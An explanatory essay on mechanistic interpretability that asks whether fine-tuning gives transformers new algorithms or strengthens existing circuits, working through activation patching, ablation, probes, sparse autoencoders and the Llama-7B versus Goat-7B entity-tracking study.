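# Does fine-tuning teach transformers new algorithms or strengthen the mechanisms they already have?

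## What fine-tuning changes and how researchers look inside a model

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller or more specific dataset. Companies use it to turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant or a coding tool, and researchers use it to adapt a model to one subject. It often raises test scores a great deal, but researchers disagree about how it changes the way the model computes its answers. The extra training might teach the model a new procedure, or it might make a procedure the model already had work more often.

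*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama-7B, a Meta language model with about seven billion parameters, to Goat-7B, a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic. Both models were tested on recalling which object was in which box, a task that involves no arithmetic. Each prompt placed seven objects in seven lettered boxes ("The apple is in Box F", and so on) and ended partway through a sentence, such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B supplied the right object in 66% of 500 prompts and Goat-7B in 82%. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%.

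Llama-7B may already have had a way of looking up what is in a box, and the arithmetic training may have made some step of it more accurate. Or the training may have built a different way of finding the object that uses other parts of the model. Either would explain the jump from 66% to 82%. To tell which happened, researchers have to compare how the model arrives at the answer internally before fine-tuning (the base model, here a raw pretrained one) and after it. Prakash and colleagues did this and concluded that fine-tuning had kept the old procedure and strengthened it. How well their evidence supports that conclusion depends on what their methods measure.

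### The parts of a transformer

Llama-7B is a transformer, as are most current language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

At each token's position the model keeps a long list of numbers, which starts out as a representation of that token alone. The model's layers then add to the list, one after another. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If a₁ is what the attention part of layer 1 adds and m₁ is what its MLP part adds, then after two layers the stream at a position is

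h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the starting representation. (This leaves out a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also do in their survey of the field.) Because the stream is a sum, one can take out a single term, or swap it for another, and watch what happens to the output. Most of the methods below depend on this.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, then converts the match scores into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions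 the head takes information from, while the values determine what information it moves. A head "attends to" a token when that token gets a large weight. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Roughly speaking, they transform the information already there, and they often retrieve stored facts.

A model's weights are its learned matrices, which stay the same whatever the prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular prompt. Fine-tuning changes only the weights, but researchers can learn almost nothing about what a few billion altered weights now do by reading their values, so they mostly study activations, prompt by prompt.

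### Ways of fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, the product BA of two thin matrices, which it adds to a weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two matrices in a rank-8 correction hold 65,536 in total. Even with this restriction, Goat-7B, a LoRA model, scored 82% on the boxes task, the same as a counterpart that Prakash and colleagues trained on the same arithmetic data without LoRA.

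Methods also differ in what the training rewards. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the one marked as better more probable relative to the other. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model generate its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Any of these can be used with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

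### Circuits and ablation

The standard teaching example for looking inside a model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper tests GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "Mary". It calls this task indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap was 3.56 logits, or odds of about 35 to 1. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because many words other than names can follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on IOI. Figures for the same model and task can vary widely with the prompts and the scoring.

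A model can solve the task simply by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues found groups of heads that match these steps. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat. At the end of the sentence, S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) read that signal and change the queries of the Name Mover Heads so that those heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy her name to the output. These groups and some supporting ones contain 26 heads in total.

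Such a set of parts is called a circuit. In a graph of the whole model, the nodes are components, and an edge connects two components when one's output feeds the other. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for some behaviour. Saying that a circuit performs a task means that the model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is turned off.

Switching a component off is called ablation. A crude method is to set the component's output to zero, but later components may rely on its usual average, so the model can do worse because zero is an unusual value rather than because information was lost. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names. After this ablation, a head's output still indicates that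 a name belongs in that position, but no longer indicates which name or that one of them occurred twice.

Ablation is still an imprecise test. A model needs many abilities at once to respond to a prompt (reading English, parsing the clause, telling the names apart), and its output gets worse if the ablated component mattered to any of them.

### Patching

Activation patching is a narrower test, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with its output from another run, on a prompt that differs in one chosen respect. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes the procedure as two prompts and three runs. For IOI, it could go as follows.

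1. Run the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink, and save the activations. The model favours "Mary".
2. Run a corrupted prompt, identical except that Mary gives the drink. The model now favours "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the output saved from the clean run.

Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted one, and the patch brings it to 0. The patch has closed half of the gap, since (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5. Both prompts contain the same two names in the same opening positions, so the head's output must carry some information about which name occurs twice. The head may not have computed this information itself. In the clean run, a head late in the model receives information from the heads before it, so patching it can restore the answer even if those earlier heads did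 most of the computation.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters. The procedure above, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to keep it. The two tests can give different results. If the answer requires both components A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, so the necessity test finds both. But restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, so the sufficiency test finds neither. If either component is enough on its own, the sufficiency test finds both and the necessity test finds neither.

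GPT-2 small contains backup components of this sort. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads, the copying was taken over by heads that normally do not move the name, called Backup Name Mover Heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which other backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. With that much compensation, researchers would still detect the original component but would greatly underestimate its importance.

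The corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment can find. Swapping which person gives the drink shows where the model tracks which name is repeated. Replacing the names with new ones, while keeping the grammar the same, shows where the model represents the names. Patching can't detect a component that behaves the same in the original and corrupted prompts, even if the task depends on it, so the circuit a paper reports for a task may be incomplete.

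Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from a head, whereas ordinary patching changes what every later component receives from it. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They first patched the direct paths from each head to the logits and found three late heads, the Name Movers, that push towards the right name. They then patched the paths into those heads' queries and found four S-Inhibition Heads. Path patching can also distinguish two cases that ordinary patching confuses. In one, component A influences the output only through component B. In the other, A acts on the output directly and B only strengthens or weakens the signal. This distinction is useful for testing whether fine-tuning amplifies an existing signal. Because there are so many paths to test, researchers often use a gradient-based approximation, edge attribution patching,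 for larger models.

Patching shows that a component causally affects the model's output on these prompts, but finding out what the component does takes further experiments. Wang and colleagues checked their Name Movers by calculating what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Together, this result and the patching justify the name "mover".

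### Faithfulness

Researchers test a candidate circuit by measuring how much of the model's behaviour it reproduces. Prakash and colleagues define faithfulness as F(circuit) / F(model), where F is accuracy on the task and the circuit's accuracy is measured with all other heads mean-ablated. In Goat-7B, a circuit they first identified in Llama-7B answered 73% of the box prompts correctly, and the full model answered 82%, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0.73 / 0.82 = 0.89. Random sets of the same number of heads scored about 1%, so the number of heads alone doesn't explain the circuit's score.

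Papers use different formulas, and the result depends on which one is used. For instance, subtracting the chance score of 0.14 from both accuracies gives 0.87. The circuit also includes only attention heads, and every MLP layer stayed on, so the finding is much more about how information moves between positions than about how the model transforms it.

The missing 11% is harder to interpret, because the ratio is the same whether the heads outside the circuit do more of the same work or something else. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria to faithfulness: completeness (the circuit includes every part the model uses for the task) and minimality (it includes no unused parts). Their own circuit failed the most demanding of these tests. This is not unusual, as Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

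A high score also doesn't prove that the heads in a circuit do the same job in two models. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that a single attention head can serve several unrelated functions. Finding the same heads in a circuit before and after fine-tuning is good evidence of continuity, but researchers still have to test what those heads do in each model separately.

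### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Circuits are about components. Other tools look at what the activations contain.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. For example, a researcher could record the residual stream at the last word of many IOI sentences and train a probe to predict whether the repeated name was the first or the second mentioned. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can read out.

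A probe can read a property from a model's activations even if the model makes no use of it, because activations contain leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream reads. The probe may also be detecting a different property that correlates with the intended one. Researchers can guard against a probe that merely memorises by training a second one on random labels and comparing the accuracies. To find out whether the model relies on the information, they have to intervene on the activations. Amnesic probing removes the direction that the probe reads and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the information probably mattered, though imperfect removal can also damage neighbouring information. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. So when a probe works better after fine-tuning, the property has become easier to read out, but the model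 does not necessarily compute its answer from it.

Training a probe requires choosing a property in advance, whereas researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find properties they haven't specified. SAEs are designed to address the problem that a single neuron often reacts to several unrelated things. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the activation has dimensions, and reconstructs each activation h as approximately Dz, where D is the dictionary and z contains the strength of each direction. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of z, so that only a few directions are active at a time. Researchers then inspect the texts on which a direction is active and give it a label, such as "Arabic text". They call these labelled directions features.

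A feature's label is a guess until someone switches the feature on or off and sees the expected effect. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. A general feature can also miss cases it should cover. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of the general feature's direction.

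These weaknesses matter most when researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning. A feature that dictionary methods find only in the fine-tuned model may be new, or it may be an existing feature whose direction fine-tuning rotated. Researchers cannot reliably tell these cases apart with current dictionary methods.

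## What it means for two models to run the same algorithm

A model's behaviour is the answers it gives. Its algorithm is the sequence of intermediate quantities it computes on the way to an answer, and how it derives each one from the last. Its components are the heads and MLP layers that compute these quantities, and its representations are the vectors that the components pass to each other. Fine-tuning can change some of these without changing others. In GPT-2 small's name task, "this name occurs twice" is an intermediate quantity, the Duplicate Token Heads compute it, and the direction they write to the residual stream represents it. Another model could compute the same quantity with other heads, or with the same heads writing in another direction, and still run the same algorithm.

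Two models can also behave identically but run different algorithms. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition, where totals wrap around like hours on a clock. People might solve it by adding and carrying, but a small transformer learned a method based on Fourier transforms (roughly, it turned the numbers into angles and added the angles). Both methods give the right answers, so you couldn't tell them apart from test scores. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation of a network into a "what", which is the algorithm, and a "where", which is the part of the network that runs it. Circuit studies of fine-tuning measure the "where" fairly directly but infer much of what they conclude about the "what".

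### Capabilities and their domains

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, define what it is for a model to have a capability. They split each input x into a part i, which identifies the task, and a part d, which is the data to work on. A capability is a map f from data to answers. A model M possesses it if, for every input x in a stated domain, there is some layer l at which a linear readout of the model's activations gives the right value:

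Readₗ(M(x)) = f(d)

Jain and colleagues use an 8-bit adder, a circuit that can only hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, to show why the domain matters. It adds 100 and 100 correctly, but given 200 and 100 it returns 44, because 300 needs a ninth bit and the circuit drops it (300 − 256 = 44). Nothing in the output shows that it is wrong. Jain and colleagues would say that the circuit possesses addition over 8-bit numbers, and that "it can add" is too loose. Likewise, if a language model adds two-digit numbers before fine-tuning and four-digit numbers afterwards, its capability has a wider domain, but its algorithm may or may not have changed.

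Since the readout can happen at an intermediate layer, a model can possess a capability that never shows in its output, so a fine-tuned model that seems to have lost an ability may still have it. But a model can meet the definition however it computes f. A model that adds by carrying digits and one that adds by combining angles possess the same capability, so claiming that fine-tuning preserved a capability is weaker than claiming that it preserved the algorithm. The linear readout is also a probe, and a probe can find information the model never uses. Jain and colleagues call their definition idealised, and they mostly apply it to small models doing tasks they designed themselves.

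### What fine-tuning can do to a mechanism

The mildest outcome is strengthening, where the algorithm stays the same and one or more of its steps become more accurate or more influential.

Fine-tuning can also extend an existing algorithm to a new input format. A model that can add "27 + 38" but fails on "twenty-seven plus thirty-eight" may only need to learn to convert the words into the vectors its adder takes as input. Models already use some of the same components across formats. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads whose outputs decode to words related to the task and found that, on average, 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples.

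A wrapper keeps the old map f and applies a small learned transformation g to its result, so the model computes g∘f. In one of Jain and colleagues' tasks, a model that can count one letter has to learn to count another. Suppose it can count a's, and every string in the fine-tuning data has two more b's than a's. The model can then get the number of b's right on all of that data by counting the a's and adding two, but it would wrongly answer five for a string with three of each. Jain and colleagues call a capability strongly relevant to the new task if g∘f is right on the whole distribution that the training data came from, and weakly relevant if, as here, it is right only on the training data.

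Rewiring changes which components pass information to which. The algorithm can stay the same, as when a different head delivers the same signal, or change, as when a component starts using a signal it used to ignore.

Finally, a model may acquire a new procedure, which computes an intermediate quantity that the base model never computed, or a new composition, which feeds the result of one old step into another for the first time. People disagree about whether a composition counts as a new algorithm, since all of its parts existed before. It does if an algorithm includes how each quantity is derived from the last.

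### A model that forgets to carry

These outcomes are easy to confuse. A model might add two-digit numbers one column at a time and never carry. For 27 + 38, it writes 5 for 7 + 8 and 5 for 2 + 3, which gives 55. After fine-tuning on correct sums, it answers 65. It may have learned to carry, it may have memorised corrections, or it may already have had a carry signal and started to use it correctly.

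Memorisation is the easiest of these to test for, using sums that were not in the training data. If 46 + 47 was one of them, a model that had memorised whole sums would still answer 83 instead of 93. But a model could instead memorise which pairs of units digits add up to ten or more. There are 45 such pairs out of 100, and a model that added ten whenever it saw one would get every two-digit sum right. That lookup table is a carry step, since it takes the units digits and passes a yes or no to the tens column.

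Longer sums show how general the carry step is. In 147 + 258, the tens column overflows only because of the carry from the units. A model that carries in every column gets the correct answer, 405, while one that uses its table only on the units column gets 305. A model that gets 305 could still have a real carry step that works only on numbers of up to two digits.

It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning created a carry signal or the base model already had one. A researcher could train a linear probe on the base model's activations to predict whether a sum needs a carry, but the probe's success would be weak evidence that the model computes the carry. A carry happens when two digits add up to at least ten, and the probe can do that addition itself if the activations encode the size of each digit.

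Patching is more informative if the prompts are well chosen. The sums 27 + 38 and 21 + 34 have the same tens digits, and both answers end in 5, but only the first needs a carry. The researcher could look in the fine-tuned model for an early component whose output changes the second answer from 55 to 65 when it is copied over from the first sum. The researcher could then run the fine-tuned model on 27 + 38 and replace that component's output with the same component's output in the base model for the same sum. If the answer is still 65, the base model already produced a usable carry signal, and fine-tuning changed how later components use it. If the answer drops to 55, the base model either lacked the signal or encoded it in a form that the fine-tuned model can't use.

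If the base model already had the signal, whether fine-tuning strengthened an old mechanism depends on what the base model did with that signal. One could remove the signal from the base model's run on 27 + 38 and check whether the logit of 6 in the tens place falls relative to the logit of 5. If it does, the base model was using the signal too weakly to change the answer, and fine-tuning strengthened it. If the gap between the two logits doesn't change, no later component was using the signal to choose the tens digit. In that case, fine-tuning built a new connection between old parts, and the algorithm changed because the tens digit now depends on something it didn't depend on before.

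### The argument for strengthening

Prakash and colleagues argue that fine-tuning only strengthened an existing mechanism in the case of Llama-7B and Goat-7B. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion, and each step could fail for a different reason.

1. The base model has a mechanism for the task. This is false if no part of the base model computes the intermediate quantities that the task requires. Llama-7B already did far better than chance on the boxes task, so the premise is easy to accept there. For a task on which the base model scores at chance it is in doubt from the start, although a chance score doesn't refute it, as a weak signal may never reach the output.
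2. The same components carry the behaviour after fine-tuning. This is false if the fine-tuned model does just as well without them, or if they reproduce little of its performance on their own.
3. Those components play the same roles. This is false if a head that used to pass on the position of a box now passes on its label, even if ablating the head does as much damage as before.
4. The gain comes from better signals within those components. This is false if giving the base model the fine-tuned versions of the signals doesn't help it, or if the improvement comes from somewhere else.
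5. So the gain didn't need a new algorithm.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because all four premises could be true even if the algorithm were partly new. Suppose fine-tuning added a group of heads that compute the position of the right box in a new way and pass the result to the old heads. The old heads would still produce the behaviour, play the same roles and pass on better signals. The argument also needs the premise that no component outside the shared ones computes a new intermediate quantity.

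When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the arithmetic-tuned models from scratch, they found 175 heads, roughly a superset of the 72 in Llama-7B's circuit. They report that the added heads do the same jobs as the old ones, which is the kind of evidence needed to judge whether the models run the same algorithm. But they examined only attention heads, so they would have missed a new step inside an MLP layer.

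### Why shared heads settle so little

A high number of heads shared by two circuits is weaker evidence for the second premise than it looks, though studies often rely on it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the name task with one about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. A prompt in the second task lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Yet one step works in opposite ways, since the later heads use the repeated name in the name task to determine which word to ignore, but use the repeated object in the colour task to determine where to look.

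Merullo and colleagues reasonably consider the two tasks algorithmically similar, because both involve detecting a repetition and using it to choose a word to copy. They also point out that the name circuit shares essentially no heads with the circuit for another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one. The 78% overlap is therefore meaningful, but it can still occur when a step has changed, and researchers comparing a model before and after fine-tuning want to find that step.

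Some components appear in a circuit because almost every task needs them. In Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the token that marks the start of the text, which often means that a head is doing nothing. A head can also do different work in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations* describes a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose output decodes to words about cities when the task is to name capitals, and to words about companies when the task is to match products to their makers. A shared output format can also inflate overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that a symbolic task and one in ordinary language shared some heads, but both required a yes or no answer, so some of those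 heads may only have helped to produce it.

Even the number of top-scoring heads two models share can depend on how ties are broken. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares two models trained with RL, one of them with 75% of its weights set to zero. On one set of prompts, the overlap between their ten top-scoring heads was 0.67 (shared heads divided by all heads on either list), or about eight heads in common. However, many heads had equal scores, and breaking the ties at random sharply reduced the overlap.

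Conversely, a model can keep the same algorithm after the heads that carried it out stop doing so. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used public checkpoints to track the Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week lost that behaviour, while a head six layers later gained it. Performance on the tasks held steady.

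To see whether the algorithm for the name task had changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified heads at each checkpoint by what they did, not by their position in the network. They then measured how much each of three steps depended on the expected type of head. For example, for the step in which S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers, they divided the effect of ablating the S-Inhibition Heads by the effect of ablating every head upstream of the Name Movers. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output, and they didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

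This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the components that carry it out change, although a score of 50% doesn't rule out other changes in the remaining half. The evidence is also limited to pretraining and to a task easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

### When several explanations fit

So far I have assumed that each model has one circuit and one algorithm to find.

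Méloux and colleagues tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly, and each could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where interventions had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicted. They found such places for both algorithms, 159 in total.

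Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, up to about four gates. Language models are much larger and trained on far more tasks, so these results are hard to extrapolate to them, and Méloux and colleagues say that toy networks may not be representative.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem in real language models. In their copying task, the model sees A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and should produce D. They ran an automated circuit search on five Pythia models, using common words in some runs and rare ones in others, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, which would usually suggest different mechanisms. But connections found only with one kind of word also helped with the others, and in all but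 the smallest model, the connections shared by the circuits for most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits.

The tests could detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. With the same procedure, they found that the two rules used different circuits and did different things.

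Because several circuits or algorithms can fit the same model equally well, finding a different circuit after fine-tuning is weak evidence of rewiring. Researchers first need to know how much the circuit varies when they repeat the search on the same model, and then whether each model's circuit works in the other. Having several possible explanations is less of a problem for the claim that nothing changed, which only requires both models to respond alike to the same tests. Still, if two algorithms fit the base model equally well, fine-tuning could move the model from one to the other without changing any of the test results.

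### Tests that say more

A role-specific counterfactual is a patching experiment in which each hypothesis about a head's role predicts a different answer. Prakash and colleagues built several for the boxes task. In one, the first prompt puts a book, a cup and a computer in boxes A, B and C and asks what is in box C. The second puts a document, a pot and a cross in boxes X, Y and Z and asks what is in box X. They copy a head's output from the first prompt into the second. The model should answer "computer" if the head carries the object itself, and "cross", the third object in the second prompt, if it carries the object's position. Running the same test on both models shows whether the head has the same role in each, which an overlap count can't show.

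Controls from a different task also help. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied whether models follow the prompt when it contradicts what they have memorised. Their base models were already instruction-tuned. They note that overlap can be high even between unrelated tasks, so they also ablated the heads that mattered most for these conflicts. This cut the gap between the right and wrong answers by 6.76 logits on the conflict task but by only 0.35 on a matched memory test. They also estimated a direction in the base model's activations and checked whether it controlled the trained models' behaviour. This test doesn't depend on which heads are involved.

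Cross-model patching provides evidence about the fourth premise by inserting the fine-tuned model's signals into the base model, one group of components at a time. A successful patch shows that the base model can use the improved signal, but it is weaker evidence about where the improvement arose, particularly for late heads, whose output may already contain the finished answer. A failed patch is ambiguous because the two models may run the same algorithm with incompatible vectors.

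Merullo and colleagues' work on the colour task shows the same limit within one model. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the questions right. The three heads that suppress wrong names in the name task were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and one other to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, so the later heads were evidently able to use a better signal. But the researchers had specified which colours were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have identified them with its existing parts.

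Weight copying avoids some of this because it moves a component's trained weights into the other model, rather than its finished output, so the component has to compute its output from that model's signals. In the carrying example, one could copy the weights of the component that writes the tens digit from the fine-tuned model into the base model. If the base model then answered 65, it must have been supplying a usable carry signal. If it still answered 55, the signal might be missing, or the copied component might depend on other changes that fine-tuning made.

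## Circuits that stay the same and work better

Prakash and colleagues ran several of these tests on the boxes task. They used four models: the pretrained Llama-7B; the arithmetic-tuned Goat-7B; FLoat-7B, a version of Goat trained without LoRA; and Vicuna-7B, which is Llama-7B fine-tuned on chatbot conversations that users had shared.

In these prompts, no objects move between boxes, and the list ("The apple is in Box F") uses a different word order from the question ("Box F contains the"). If the wording matched, a model could find the earlier copy of the phrase and repeat the next word without working out which object is in which box.

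### How Llama-7B finds the object

Prakash and colleagues used path patching on 300 prompts, working backwards from the output, and collected 90 heads. They dropped those that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. They count a head once for each token position where it matters, so one head in layer 11 appears in three of the circuit's four groups.

For example, a prompt might start with an apple in Box F, then list the contents of six other boxes, and end with "Box F contains the". The circuit works roughly as follows.

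1. At the first "F", five *structure readers* attend to the words of that clause and gather information about it.
2. At the second "F", 20 *position detectors* pick up this information and write a signal about where in the list the right object is.
3. At the final "the", seven *position transmitters* copy that signal over from the second "F".
4. Also at the final "the", 40 *value fetchers* use the signal in their queries. It makes them attend to "apple", and they copy the word to the output.

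The model therefore gets its answer from the word "apple", not from the letter "F". A separate experiment supports this. The researchers stopped the final word from attending to chosen earlier words and found that it needed two of them: the letter in the question, which it reads in the early layers, and the correct object, which it reads in later ones. Blocking a randomly chosen word did no harm.

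### Position, label or object

To find out what each group of heads passes on, the researchers copied head outputs from one prompt to another, as in the earlier example with the book, the cup and the computer. That example can also test for labels if the first prompt puts the computer in Box Y instead of Box C and asks about Box Y. The second prompt still has a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The answer should still change to "computer" if the heads carry the object and to "cross" if they carry its position, but it should now change to "pot" if they carry the label Y. If they carry none of these, the answer should remain "document".

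Prakash and colleagues ran a separate test for each possibility. Several heads often share a signal, so patching them one at a time can miss it, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. They used a method called desiderata-based component masking, which gives each head a mask value W (1 leaves the head alone, 0 swaps in its output from the other prompt) and adjusts the values by gradient descent to minimise

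L = −logit(target word) + λ Σ(1 − W)

The first term rewards swaps that produce the target word, such as "cross" in the position test. The second slightly penalizes every swap (λ was 0.01), so the method searches for a small set of heads that is enough to change the answer.

The object test picked out all 40 value fetchers. The position test picked out 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors. None of the tests picked out any structure readers, whose name only describes where they attend. In a talk on the paper, Prakash and colleagues said the function of the structure readers remains a mystery.

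The position signal is also more complicated than the names suggest. In follow-up tests on the transmitters, the patched model named the object at the predicted position 38% of the time when the first prompt had extra words between an object and its box. The rate was 25% when the list started with an extra clause, and 16% when one box was described in reverse order ("Box C contains the disk"), which is about the rate expected from guessing among seven objects. The researchers speculate that the model counts object-and-box pairs from the start of the text and also tracks how each sentence relates the object to the box.

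### The same heads after fine-tuning

Next they ran Llama-7B's circuit inside each fine-tuned model, using that model's own weights and mean-ablating the other heads. The last column shows the average for ten random sets with the same number of heads at the same positions.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Llama's circuit alone | Faithfulness | Random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
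| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (full) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

According to the paper's abstract, the old circuit performs better inside the fine-tuned models than all of Llama-7B does. That is true of Goat and FLoat but not of Vicuna. Vicuna hardly improved on the task (with 500 prompts, one point is well within sampling error), so it has no gain to explain. It is more useful for showing that a lot of training on something else can leave the circuit in place.

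The faithfulness of 0.89 measures how much of Goat's overall performance the old heads reproduce, but they account for a smaller share of its improvement over Llama. Goat scores 16 points higher than Llama, and the old heads alone reproduce 7 of those points. For FLoat, they reproduce 6 of 16. This split is rough because heads interact, but most of the improvement seems to need heads outside the original circuit.

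The original heads keep their roles after fine-tuning. Patching the same heads in each model showed that the value fetchers carried the object, and the transmitters and detectors carried its position. The value fetchers got better at this in every fine-tuned model, by 20% in Goat, but the transmitters and detectors improved only in FLoat.

### Moving Goat's signals into Llama

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model patching to find out which step had improved. They patched one group of heads at a time from Goat into Llama, then did the same with FLoat.

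Replacing only the outputs of Llama's value fetchers with those from the fine-tuned models raised its performance to their level, and doing the same with only the position transmitters gave a smaller but substantial gain. Llama could use the fine-tuned models' outputs, so the models' signals had evidently stayed compatible.

The value fetchers are late heads whose output is more or less the finished answer, so copying that output from a model that is right 82% of the time should give about 82% accuracy. The transmitter result is better evidence for strengthening. Transmitters send later heads a signal about where the object is, and Llama's own value fetchers still had to use that signal to find it. Evidently they could use a better signal than Llama normally produces.

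However, the researchers chose the heads to patch from Goat's circuit, not Llama's. They patched 56 value fetchers, at most 27 of which were value fetchers in Llama's circuit, and 15 transmitters, at most six of which were transmitters in Llama's. So the experiment can't separate old heads that got better from heads that fine-tuning recruited. Prakash and colleagues speculate that both contributed.

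Jeon and Strube (2025) report in *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models* that fine-tuning small models with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, greatly improved them on tasks about entities and increased their attention to the words for those entities. This fits the idea of sharper retrieval, although attention weights alone can't show what made it sharper.

### What the added heads do

When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat for a circuit from scratch, every group had more heads than in Llama. The last column counts the heads that the masking method linked to each group's role.

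| Group | Llama | Goat | In both | Role identified in Goat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 | 56 |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 | 15 |
| Position detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 | 18 |
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 | 5 | none |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 89 |

They call the new circuit approximately a superset of the old one, which slightly overstates the overlap, since a quarter of the old heads are no longer in the same group. FLoat's circuit also has 175 heads and shares 54 with Llama's. The old heads with the largest effects mostly stayed influential.

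Prakash and colleagues argue that the hundred or so extra heads do the same jobs as the old ones, and so aren't evidence that fine-tuning built something new. They base this on a second round of masking and patching. In Goat's and FLoat's own circuits, they again found one group of heads that carried the object and two that carried its position. If arithmetic training had taught the models to track boxes by label instead, these tests should have detected it.

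But the reply covers only some of the added heads. The masking method linked 59 of Llama's 72 heads to a role, compared with only 89 of Goat's 175. The method penalises every extra head, so the others may be redundant. The number of structure readers grew most in proportion, and nobody knows what they do in either model.

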